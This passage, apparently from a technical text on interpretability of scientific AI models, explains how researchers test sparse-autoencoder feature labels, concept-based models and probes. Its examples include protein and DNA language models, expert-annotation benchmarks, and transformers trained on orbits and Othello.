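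Leakage can also undermine one of the main advantages of these models: a person can correct a concept and let the model recalculate its answer. If someone confirms that a duck on a lake has webbed feet by changing the concept's value from 0.93 to 1, the model may wrongly switch its answer to "gull". *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates in its title that correcting only some concepts can do harm and that some leakage is harmless.

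Leakage is riskier on new data. In photographs from a zoo, the model might give webbed feet a value of 0.8, which was rare in the final step's training data. Concept embedding models (CEMs), which use a list of numbers for each concept, and hybrid models, which add numbers that have no named concept, leave more room for leakage. Correcting every named concept may not remove all of the leaked information.

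*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) plotted these models' internal concept values on shifted data in two dimensions, before and after the concepts were corrected. In CEMs and hybrid models, the values for shifted images moved away from those for familiar images. In MixCEM, which was designed to prevent this, they stayed within the familiar range and closely matched the original pattern once all the concepts were correct. Corrections on shifted data were also much more effective in MixCEM than in IntCEM, another variant of CEM. The plots suggest a reason for this but don't prove it, because a two-dimensional plot can distort distances between points.

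In an unfamiliar domain, nobody may know the right concept values, so researchers can't always test a model by correcting the values it predicts. They could instead round every value to 0 or 1 and measure accuracy again on both old and new data. If accuracy falls from 95 to 80 per cent, for example, the model was using more than a yes-or-no answer for each concept. Some of that drop may not indicate a fault, since a value of 0.6 can express real uncertainty about a concept.

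### A test before using a tool on new data

Researchers can check whether an explanation still works without knowing the correct biology, because the test compares it with the model's behaviour:

1. Fix the explanation. Keep the labels, feature directions or simplified copy exactly as they were on the old data.
2. Take examples from the old data that played no part in building the explanation, and a similar number from the new data. Match them for length where possible.
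3. Use the explanation to predict something measurable about the model, such as when a feature fires, which output the model gives, or how the output changes when someone removes a feature.
4. Repeat the test with a control, such as random features or labels that belong to other features.
5. Compare the explanation's advantage over the control on the two sets of data. Report separate results for different kinds of prediction, since an average can hide a failure.

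Suppose biologists want to use labels from bacterial DNA on human DNA. They test whether each label predicts when its feature fires, with equal numbers of active and inactive stretches, and get these invented results:

| Measure | Bacterial DNA | Human DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the DNA model | 80% | 78% |
| Accuracy of the labels | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy of labels from other features | 60% | 62% |
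| Advantage of the correct labels | 30 points | 13 points |

The model works almost as well on human DNA, but the labels lose more than half their advantage. If each label accuracy was measured on 100 independent examples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 17-point drop in label accuracy runs from about 0 to 34 points. With 1,000 examples each, it narrows to about 12 to 22 points, which is enough to conclude that the labels are less reliable on human DNA.

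The biologists could then write new labels from part of the human data and test them on the rest. If the advantage returns, the old labels were too narrow. If it doesn't, they could retrain the SAE on human DNA to test whether its features were the problem, much as Kendiukhov's experiment with several tissues did for single-cell models. If new features don't help either, the model may not represent human DNA in a form that an SAE can find.

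## Agreement with what experts have already recorded

Most studies of protein and genome models compare explanations with existing biological records as well as with the model's behaviour. Researchers note where in a sequence a feature fires and look up what biologists have recorded there. If the two match closely, they use the record to name the feature, and the match suggests that the model has learned something real.

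### Matching a feature to a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn from millions of these strings, often by predicting letters hidden during training. Swiss-Prot, the expert-curated section of the UniProt database, records what many parts of known proteins do. An annotation can mark a single amino acid, such as one that binds a metal, or a domain, which is a longer stretch that forms a distinct structural or functional unit.

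In 2024, Simon and Zou introduced InterPLM, a method for matching SAE features to Swiss-Prot, and applied it to ESM-2, a family of protein language models. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same scoring. For each pair of a feature and a recorded concept, it works as follows:

1. Rescale the feature's activity to run from 0 to 1, and choose a level above which it counts as firing.
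2. Calculate precision by amino acid, as the share of firing amino acids that lie in a region annotated with the concept.
3. Calculate recall by region, as the share of annotated regions in which the feature fires.
4. Combine the two into F1, and count a match if it exceeds 0.5.

Suppose Swiss-Prot lists four copies of a protein domain in the test proteins, each 50 amino acids long. A feature fires on 20 amino acids, 16 inside three of the copies and 4 elsewhere. Precision, calculated by amino acid, is 16/20 = 0.8. Recall, calculated by copy, is 3/4 = 0.75, so F1 is 0.77. If recall were also calculated by amino acid, it would be 16/200 = 0.08, and F1 would fall to 0.15.

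Counting by region is reasonable, because a feature may respond to one characteristic turn in a domain and still identify the domain reliably. But the resulting label covers more of the protein than the feature responds to. In the example, the feature fires on only 8 per cent of the domain it is named after. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, found four ESM-2 features that all matched the same entry, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". On one protein, the first fired at both ends of a group of helices, the second in the middle of that group, the third on the pieces connecting it to another group, and the fourth on a later helical region. A biologist who saw only the database label would think the SAE had found four copies of the same feature.

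Simon and Zou also compared SAE features with the model's individual neurons, and Parsan and colleagues report that the neurons captured the concepts far less well. This is good evidence that the SAE makes the information easier to find. Showing that the information comes from the model's training requires a different control, an untrained copy of the protein model with its own SAE.

### The same test on a small and a large model

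Parsan and colleagues trained SAEs on two versions of ESM-2, one with 8 million parameters and one with 3 billion. The larger version supplies the activations for ESMFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. Each SAE had 20,480 features, with 100 active at a time. The test covered 476 concepts and about 31 million amino acids. Parsan and colleagues tried two SAE designs, so some entries below are ranges:

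| Type of concept | Concepts tested | Matched in the large model | Matched in the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein domains | 256 | 193–195 | 50–72 |
| Other regions | 55 | 19–20 | 10–13 |
| Short motifs | 37 | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| All types, including some not shown | 476 | 233 | 72–95 |

The large model's features scored higher on more than 400 of the concepts, by 0.25 on average. The annotations and scoring were the same, so the large model most likely represents more of this biology, or represents it in a form that an SAE can separate more easily.

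The low count for motifs is harder to interpret, because the model, the SAE or incomplete annotations could each be responsible.

Parsan and colleagues also tested whether the SAE preserved the information ESMFold needs. They replaced the activations of one ESM-2 layer with the SAE's reconstruction, removed all the other layers' activations, and predicted the structures of 17 proteins. The average error was 3.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.9 when they kept that layer's original activations and 15.1 when they removed every layer's activations. The SAE as a whole therefore preserved the structural information, but the result doesn't show that the named features carried it.

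Their evidence for a particular feature comes from one protein, myoglobin. When they weakened a feature that tracks how strongly amino acids repel water, the predicted structure exposed 31.5 per cent more of its surface to water, as one would expect from the label. They acknowledge that a simpler method, such as a probe, might have had the same effect.

### How many features get a name

The number of matched concepts doesn't show how many of the SAE's features match a concept, because one concept can match many features and most features may match none. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, counted both the matched concepts and the matched features. RumiFold is a general language model that they trained to predict protein structures and then to answer questions about what proteins do. It first processes the protein and stores activations for each amino acid in what they call its memory,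 which it reads when it answers.

The SAEs trained on the memory had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. The candidate labels were 562 Swiss-Prot concepts that apply to particular amino acids and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins. A feature received a label only if it predicted the concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size did. By this rule, 13.7 per cent of the features received a label, compared with 1.1 per cent for the untrained SAE. The gap shows that training the SAE matters, but the comparison doesn't test whether training the language model does.

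Most of the labelled features detected a protein family or domain and fired on a few amino acids of each member. About one feature in a hundred was specific to one kind of amino acid. The best of these detected histidines that bind ubiquinone, with an F1 of 0.96, and another detected cysteines that form disulfide bonds, with an F1 of 0.75.

Lu and colleagues ran the same analysis on ESM-C, the protein model that supplies RumiFold's input. They counted how many concepts had a dedicated feature:

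| SAE trained on | Features with a label | Domains and motifs covered (of 179) | Binding sites covered (of 141) | Active sites covered (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold before its final training on protein function | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold after that training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |

ESM-C has the highest share of labelled features (the first column) but covers the fewest concepts in every other column, because many of its labelled features detect protein families. RumiFold does best in those other columns, so which model looks better depends on which columns a paper reports.

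Lu and colleagues did not ablate any of the labelled features, so the labels show only where the features fire. They did use the annotations to test whether the model relies on the recorded sites. In 1,448 enzymes that RumiFold correctly called catalytic, they replaced the amino acids that carry out the reaction, along with two neighbours on each side. The model changed its answer for 32 per cent of the enzymes, compared with 3 per cent when they replaced the same number of other amino acids. For a subset of these enzymes, they kept the altered sequence but restored the model's original memory at the catalytic sites, which recovered 90 per cent of the lost answers. Restoring it at other sites recovered 3 per cent. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses these sites than a matching feature is, although replacing them did not change its answer for most enzymes.

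### A description for every feature

Automated labelling gives a very different count. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that the developers of ESM-C released an SAE with GPT-5's descriptions of all 16,384 of its features. By these descriptions, 3,096 features fall under structural motifs, 2,984 under binding sites for other molecules and 1,189 under catalytic function.

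Lu and colleagues' SAE for ESM-C had the same number of features, with the same number active at a time, but read a different layer. Their strict rule left 79 per cent of its features without a label. Some of those features probably have a meaning that Swiss-Prot doesn't cover, and GPT-5 may have described similar ones correctly. But a language model will produce a description whenever asked, and even the "Stark" feature of the randomised network received a fluent one. The 16,384 descriptions therefore need the same prediction test and untrained control as other automated labels.

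A statistical test can also produce a high count of annotated features. Setlur and colleagues studied the 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2, the smaller of the two models that Parsan and colleagues tested. For each feature, they trained a classifier to predict where the feature fires from 44 numbers that mostly describe the shape of the protein's backbone nearby. They also tried database entries, sequence motifs and position in the chain as predictors. They shuffled the firing positions within each protein 100 times and counted a feature as annotated if any of these methods did significantly better on the real positions than on the shuffled ones. Depending on the layer, 87 to 95 per cent of features met this standard.

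Beating shuffled positions is a weak test. A feature fires on only about 1 per cent of the amino acids in a protein, so guessing gives about 0.01 on the score that Setlur and colleagues used, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A classifier that reaches 0.1 is clearly better than guessing, but most of the places it picks out will be wrong. Between 82 and 95 per cent of the features with a significant link to shape scored below 0.3, and Setlur and colleagues concentrate on those above it. The shapes also come mainly from AlphaFold, another neural network, so some of the agreement could arise because both models learned the same regularities, although a small check with structures from experiments supported the results.

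| Study | Model | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsan and colleagues | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | F1 above 0.5 | 15–20% of concepts |
| Parsan and colleagues | ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | F1 above 0.5 | 49% of concepts |
| Setlur and colleagues | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | Better than shuffled positions | 87–95% of features |
| Lu and colleagues | ESM-C | Better than an untrained SAE on held-out proteins | 21% of features |
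| Hu and colleagues | ESM-C | GPT-5 wrote a description | 100% of features |

The first and third rows describe the same network, but someone could use the first to argue that people understand little of it and the third to argue that they understand nearly all of it.

### Building the annotations into the SAE

Researchers can increase the agreement by training for it. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reserves one feature for each chosen concept and trains a predictor of that concept on annotated proteins. The predictor's weights determine what the feature responds to, apart from a scale that the SAE can adjust. Further training terms encode known relations between concepts, such as one function being a special case of another. The remaining features are trained in the usual way.

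A reserved feature is essentially a probe inside an SAE. If it scores well on held-out proteins, the concept can be read from the model's activations, but the score is not evidence that an SAE would find the concept without help. Liu and colleagues also found that their SAE tended to reconstruct activations from the other features and make little use of the reserved ones, so they raise a reserved feature to at least the average activity of the others whenever the predictor predicts that its concept is present. This is useful for building a control for a known function, but it is a reason for caution when studying how the model organises its information, because the SAE had to be pushed to use the experts' categories.

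A fair test of such an SAE would hold out entire concepts as well as proteins. For example, researchers with annotations for 100 concepts could reserve features for 80 of them and check whether the unreserved features recover the other 20.

### Starting from the concept in a genome model

Evo 2 is a DNA foundation model with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from organisms across the tree of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained SAEs on it and used a method they call contrastive feature search. They started with a known concept and searched for features that are more active where the concept is present, rather than starting with a feature and working out what it means.

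In a hypothetical search for a feature that responds to protein-coding genes, feature A has an average activity of 0.6 in coding DNA and 0.1 elsewhere, while feature B averages 2.0 and 1.9. B is more active than A in coding DNA but almost as active elsewhere, perhaps because it responds to bacterial DNA in general. The search returns A because its difference of 0.5 is larger than B's difference of 0.1.

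This works well for concepts that we would expect a DNA model to need. Brixi and colleagues found features for coding regions, for introns (stretches that cells cut out of a gene's RNA copy), and for the first and last letters of exons (the stretches that remain). These features also marked out the exons and introns in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. The signals at exon and intron boundaries are similar across mammals, so the mammoth is a fairly easy test of whether the features work on new data.

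The search is biased too, because some feature will always have the largest difference, even when the labels are shuffled. The result therefore needs to be compared with the permuted-label control. The search also misses features that correspond to no concept on the list.

One feature fires on prophages, which are virus genomes inserted into bacterial DNA, including those that biologists have annotated in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. But it also fires on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of DNA that bacteria store from past infections, and it still fired when Brixi and colleagues replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences. They concluded that the model associates spacers with viruses and had not simply memorised viral sequences. That is plausible, but the label "viral DNA" is wrong for scrambled spacers, so the feature must partly respond to the surrounding pattern of repeats.

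The feature also fired in regions where geNomad, a program that finds viral sequences, had marked no virus. Some of these regions contained genes common in prophages, such as those for integrases, enzymes that insert DNA into a genome. An F1 score based on geNomad would count these regions as errors. They could be prophages that geNomad missed, which would make this a catalogue gap. But other mobile pieces of DNA also carry integrase genes, so the feature may represent a broader category than its name suggests.

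The 2026 study *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested Evo 2 more systematically with a benchmark of human genome annotations. SAE features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, and F1 exceeded 0.7 in 26 of them. Training the SAE on several species and on longer stretches of DNA improved its recovery of human annotations. A low score can therefore reflect the SAE's training data, as with the Geneformer SAEs trained on one cell line. The comparison with raw activations supports using SAEs, but it can't measure how much Evo 2 learned.

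### A tree of life in the activations

Experts' records can also be distances. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) compared Evo 2's activations with a family tree of more than 2,400 bacterial species. Biologists had built the tree from differences in 120 genes, and the distance between two species is the total length of the branches that connect them.

Related species have similar genes, so a model that had learned nothing about evolution might still produce similar activations for them. To reduce this problem, Goodfire took 4,000-letter stretches from random places in each genome, covering about 5 per cent of it, so that the stretches from two species rarely came from the same gene. It averaged the model's activations over the second half of each stretch, where the model had some context, and then over all the stretches from a species, so that each species became one point.

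The distance between two points, measured along a path through neighbouring species, increased with their distance on the tree. The main exceptions involved one unusual order of bacteria with very small genomes. Goodfire also trained a projection onto ten dimensions in which similarity would match the tree directly. The correlation was 0.98 on the species used for training and about 0.9 on entire branches held out of training. The ten dimensions contained about 70 per cent of the variation between species.

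Random sampling removes the effect of shared genes but not that of overall composition. Suppose G and C make up 35 per cent of the letters in one species, 36 per cent in a close relative and 60 per cent in a distant one. Almost any long stretches from the first two will have similar G and C content. The frequencies of short letter combinations carry much more information of this kind. There are 340 combinations of one to four letters (4 + 16 + 64 + 256), and biologists have long known that related species use them in similar proportions.

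Goodfire itself tested this with a standard prediction program that received only such frequencies for each genome. The program predicted the species' positions in the ten-dimensional space with a correlation of about 0.9. Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 identifies the species from the style of the DNA, much as a language model can recognise an author's style from word choice, and adjusts its predictions accordingly.

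Critics accept the correlation but doubt that it shows the model represents evolutionary relationships. Any network that gives similar DNA similar activations will place related species close together, and in their view the random sampling removes only the crudest form of similarity. They also point out that a probe can read many properties from a system that never computes them. One reply is that there is some evidence the model uses the structure, because it is compact and easy to detect. The critics answer that they would expect this whether or not the model uses it, because even a random projection onto a few dimensions can preserve distances reasonably well.

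The critics have the stronger argument about evolution, given how well short-sequence frequencies predict the same space. Goodfire's idea about style is more modest and could still be right. Three further experiments would help to separate the possibilities:

- Fit the same kind of projection to the 340 frequencies instead of the activations. If its distances also reach a correlation of 0.9 on held-out branches, the activations add little to what anyone could count.
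- Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of Evo 2.
- Move a species' activations towards those of another species within the ten dimensions, and check whether the model starts to predict DNA in the second species' style. A random movement of the same size would serve as the control.

Only the third experiment would show whether the model uses the structure.

### Scoring explanations against experts' criteria

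Other fields have no equivalent of Swiss-Prot, but their experts can still say what they look for. For *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) worked with specialists on six datasets: maps of matter in the universe, light from exploding stars, polite and impolite conversation, emotional comments, chest X-rays and images from gallbladder surgery. FIX takes methods that divide an input into groups of pixels, words or measurements, and tests whether an expert would recognise those groups.

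For the two medical datasets, experts marked the relevant structures in each image. A group's score is its overlap with the best-matching structure, calculated as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Each pixel gets the average score of the groups that contain it, and the final score is the average over all pixels.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 60 show the liver and 40 the gallbladder. A method puts 50 liver pixels in one group and everything else in another. The first group's overlap with the liver is 50/60 = 0.83. The second contains the whole gallbladder and 10 liver pixels, so its overlap with the gallbladder is 40/50 = 0.8. Each group has half the pixels, so the final score is the average of the two overlaps, 0.82.

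For the other four datasets, experts supplied a formula instead of marking examples. For the maps of matter, for instance, the formula favours groups that pick out dense clusters or empty voids. A formula is more practical in an unfamiliar domain because experts only need to supply a general criterion.

Jin and colleagues found that popular methods agreed poorly with the experts. A low score means that an expert would find the groups hard to use, but the groups could still describe the model correctly. If a model relies on a hospital tag, a method that isolates the tag has found what the model uses, but it would score low on FIX because the tag is not part of the anatomy. A method that outlined the organs in every image would score well even if the model did not use them.

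*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to explanations written by language models. The benchmark has seven tasks, including predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An AI research tool drafted a list of criteria for each task, and specialists removed, added and revised criteria until they agreed. One criterion for sepsis is that people over 65 are at greater risk.

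GPT-5-mini scores each explanation by splitting it into separate claims, discarding those that are irrelevant or unsupported by the input, and grouping the rest by criterion. It then scores each group 1 if it matches its criterion completely, 0.5 if it matches partly, and 0 if it doesn't match. Discarded claims score 0, and the final score is the average over all claims. In an invented example, an explanation states that the patient is 72, that the temperature is "a bit off", that the patient seems withdrawn, and that sepsis is therefore likely. If these claims receive 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the final score is 0.375.

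To check the scoring, Havaldar and colleagues had two annotators review each of 35 explanations and found substantial agreement. The annotators were doctoral students in machine learning whom the specialists had trained. The specialists reviewed 10 to 20 claims per dataset and largely agreed with the labels, although the medical tasks needed additional revisions because their criteria often combine several symptoms.

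Havaldar and colleagues treat agreement with experts as a third property, separate from plausibility and faithfulness. A language model's training text covers what doctors look for, so the model can cite a patient's age whether or not age affected its prediction. A high T-FIX score therefore shows that an explanation uses the right medical criteria, but testing faithfulness would require changing the age and checking whether the prediction changes.

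Similar problems arise when researchers grade AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines grading by replication, in which an agent passes if it reaches a published explanation. An agent built on a language model may have read the publication during training, so it could recall the explanation without investigating. The published explanation may also be incomplete. If an agent had worked out the rho-set account of the permutation networks before Wu and colleagues did, a grader using either of the earlier papers would have marked it wrong.

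### A correct feature can fail

The same thing happens whenever a database is incomplete. Suppose a feature fires on every true binding site and nowhere else, but the database lists only a share c of those sites. Recall is 1 because the feature finds everything on the list. Precision is only c, because unlisted sites count against it. This gives

F1 = 2c / (1 + c).

If the database lists 60 per cent of the sites, the perfect feature scores 0.75. If it lists fewer than a third, the feature scores below 0.5 and fails the test that Parsan and colleagues used. A feature that fired on exactly the listed sites would score 1, although it would miss every site that biologists have yet to find. Choosing features by F1 therefore favours those that match what people have already studied. A feature for something entirely new never receives a score, because the database has no entry to compare it with.

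Lu and colleagues therefore describe their label scores as lower bounds. This is right when a feature has no label because the annotation is missing, but unlabelled features can also be artefacts of the data or the tool.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing features with properties they can calculate for any protein. Setlur and colleagues applied their descriptions of backbone shape, learned on Swiss-Prot proteins, to 50,000 protein families known only from DNA in environmental samples. Depending on the layer, backbone shape predicted the firing of at least one feature well in 5 to 16 per cent of the families. For those families, a biologist learns what local structure the feature responds to, but not what the protein does.

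Researchers can also wait for the records to improve. Biologists did not know what the human protein TMEM68 does until 2023, when experiments showed that it makes a type of fat and stops working if a particular histidine changes. Lu and colleagues had kept this protein and its close relatives out of the training on functions and sites. When RumiFold named the protein's function, 11 per cent of its attention went to that histidine, more than to any of the other 323 amino acids. Erasing the histidine from the model's memory lowered the probability of the answer "catalytic" from 0.85 to 0.65, while erasing any of 24 similarly buried amino acids had no noticeable effect.

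Lu and colleagues don't call this a discovery, because comparing TMEM68 with related enzymes would have pointed to the same histidine. The later fine-tuning data also included the cow version of the protein, with only general annotations about membranes. They chose TMEM68 partly because the answer was already known when they ran the test. Across 369 other enzymes, the model's attention distinguished annotated sites from the rest of the protein only about as well as a simple measure of how deeply each amino acid is buried.

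## Whether the model holds the knowledge attributed to it

Matching a feature to experts' records shows where it fires, and comparing the model with an untrained one shows whether training made a difference, but neither shows what the model learned. Researchers have investigated what models learn in physics, where they know the correct law, and in gene regulation, where they can reduce a gene's activity in living cells and measure what changes.

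### Predicting orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the design behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

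Accuracy like this doesn't show how the network makes its predictions. Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and anyone who knows the ellipse can predict where the planet will go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. His law also covers problems that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

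Even if an ordinary probe found the force in the network's activations, that wouldn't show that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how the network generalises when it learns a new task from very few examples.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some rules over others when several fit the same data. Someone who continues 2, 4, 8 with 16 has a bias towards doubling, although 14 would also fit (add 2, then 4, then 6). A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should be biased towards rules that depend on masses, distances and velocities.

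The method is easiest to follow in one of the simpler tests, in which a counter moves along a row of five places. The network has learned to predict sequences of the moves "left", "right" and "stay". Starting from the first place, "right, right, left" and "right" both lead to the second. The probe works as follows:

1. Assign 0 or 1 to each place at random, and label 100 sequences of moves with the number of the place where they end.
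2. Fine-tune the network on these examples, which means training it a little further.
3. Record its predictions for new sequences.
4. Repeat with new random assignments, 100 times in all, starting from the original network each time.

A network that organises sequences by place will give the same prediction for any two that end in the same place, whatever the assignment. For sequences that end in different places, its predictions will differ about half the time. Write φ(x) for the place where sequence x ends, and m(x) for the prediction after fine-tuning. The two scores are

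respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always output 1 would be perfect on the first score but fail the second.

The state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. They compared it with an "oracle", a small model that received the state directly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

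### Five wrong laws of gravity

They also tested whether the network could predict the force itself. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. The formulas could combine the masses and the distance by addition, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines. Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each:

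| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search on predictions from an oracle that found the two known states most similar to each new one and used their forces. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

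But the oracle contained only a list of examples to look up, and no physics. A model that passes this test therefore makes predictions that follow the law over the range tested, but it may not use the law to calculate them.

The table is good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network contained five other laws. All five formulas come from one fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns its best formula even if none fits well, so a different sample can easily produce a different formula.

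A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the network could not work out m₁ from the positions, and a physicist might object that this made the task impossible. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The formula for its predictions was m₁/exp(r), which is simpler but still wrong.

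### What a failed probe leaves open

A model can fail a test of its knowledge even if it has that knowledge. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 points in time and the strength of the gravitational force on it at ten of them. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models can state Newton's law of gravitation when asked, so they failed at least partly because they did not apply it.

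The results for Othello, a board game in which players place black and white pieces on an 8×8 board, raise a similar question. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on this network and on an untrained one, with the board as the state. They also fine-tuned both to predict which player had more pieces:

| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Accuracy on who has more pieces |
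|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Trained on games | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

The trained network did no better than the untrained one on the probe. But it was much better at counting pieces, which is hard to explain if training taught it nothing about the board. The two results may differ because the probe used only 210 openings in which the same moves occur in different orders.

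Vafa and colleagues state that networks with better probe scores also adapted better to new tasks about the board. They report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 with accuracy on three such tasks, but omit the signs. All three correlations are negative when recalculated from the published scores, so the networks with better combined scores adapted less well. The correlations remain negative when one untrained network with an exceptionally high combined score is excluded. A low probe score is therefore not enough to conclude that a network lacks useful knowledge of its subject.

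The probe is more informative when it compares two ways of organising the data. Different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and telling such boards apart does little to help a network predict moves. The trained transformer scored 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 at distinguishing boards with the same ones. It seems to have learned mainly what it needed to predict the next move.

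### The same orbits with a different network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the design of the orbit network prevented it from learning about forces. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own list of numbers, initially random, as language models do for words. The network therefore started with no information about which intervals were neighbours. In the trained network, Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only about 0.86. Such imprecise positions would make it difficult for the network to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

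They trained new networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added a little noise to the training inputs, because otherwise small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They varied how many past positions the network could use.

Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network can work out the pull of the star. Over a short time step Δt,

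next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

For example, a planet might circle a star at distance 1, in units where the acceleration there is also 1. In one step of Δt = 0.2, it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The acceleration points towards the star at (0, 0), so the last term is (−0.04, 0). The formula gives (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given 100 positions doesn't need the acceleration, because it can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

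Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of calculation:

| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network also predicted the planets more accurately over many steps, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing the one that represented force less precisely.

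Probing only for the force, and only in the network that sees 100 positions, would have given an R² of 0.9 and looked like a success. Force and ellipse both depend on where the planet is and how fast it moves, so any network that tracks the planet is likely to contain some information about each. Comparing the two shows which description fits better. Biologists who probe a model for one quantity should therefore also probe it for the most plausible alternatives.

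The new networks don't overturn the original result. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune them on forces, so it is still unknown whether the Newtonian network would generalise according to Newton's law. Because the star's mass was the same in every simulation, the network also never had to learn how force depends on mass.

Posner and colleagues conclude from the original orbit study that interpretation after training can't extract a mechanism the model never learned, so training has to encourage the model to learn mechanisms. The new networks support this, but their designers limited the input to two positions because they knew from Newton's mechanics that two were enough. In an unfamiliar domain, nobody knows which limit to impose.

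### Using the probe on DNA

The inductive bias probe can be useful even when nobody knows the correct biology, because its labels are arbitrary. Suppose researchers claim that a DNA model organises sequences by which of ten motifs they contain, while sceptics think it organises them by their share of G and C. Testing this requires sequences in which the two properties are unrelated.

The researchers assign 0 or 1 to each motif at random, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences, and check whether other sequences with the same motif get the same prediction. They repeat this many times, then do the same with ten bands of G and C content instead of motifs. They use an untrained copy of the model as the control. If the trained model does much better than the copy on motifs but not on G and C content, it probably learned to organise sequences by motif.

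No laboratory measurement is necessary, but someone has to propose the groups. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for methods that can automatically describe the model's knowledge.

### Attention as a map of gene regulation

Nobody has a complete equivalent of Newton's law for gene regulation. A gene is active when a cell copies it into RNA, and instruments can count these copies for thousands of genes in a single cell. Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes. Geneformer and scGPT are models trained on tens of millions of cells to predict genes or their activity from the rest of the cell. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the activity values.

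Both models are transformers. In each layer, attention weights determine how much the activations for one gene draw on those for every other gene. A layer has several independent sets of these weights, called heads. The version of Geneformer discussed here has 18 layers with 18 heads each, for a total of 324.

If the model gives gene A a high weight when it processes gene B, this could mean that A regulates B, or only that the two genes tend to be active together. Two genes controlled by the same regulator will rise and fall together, even if turning one down has no effect on the other. The developers of both models present inferring regulation from these weights as an important use of the models.

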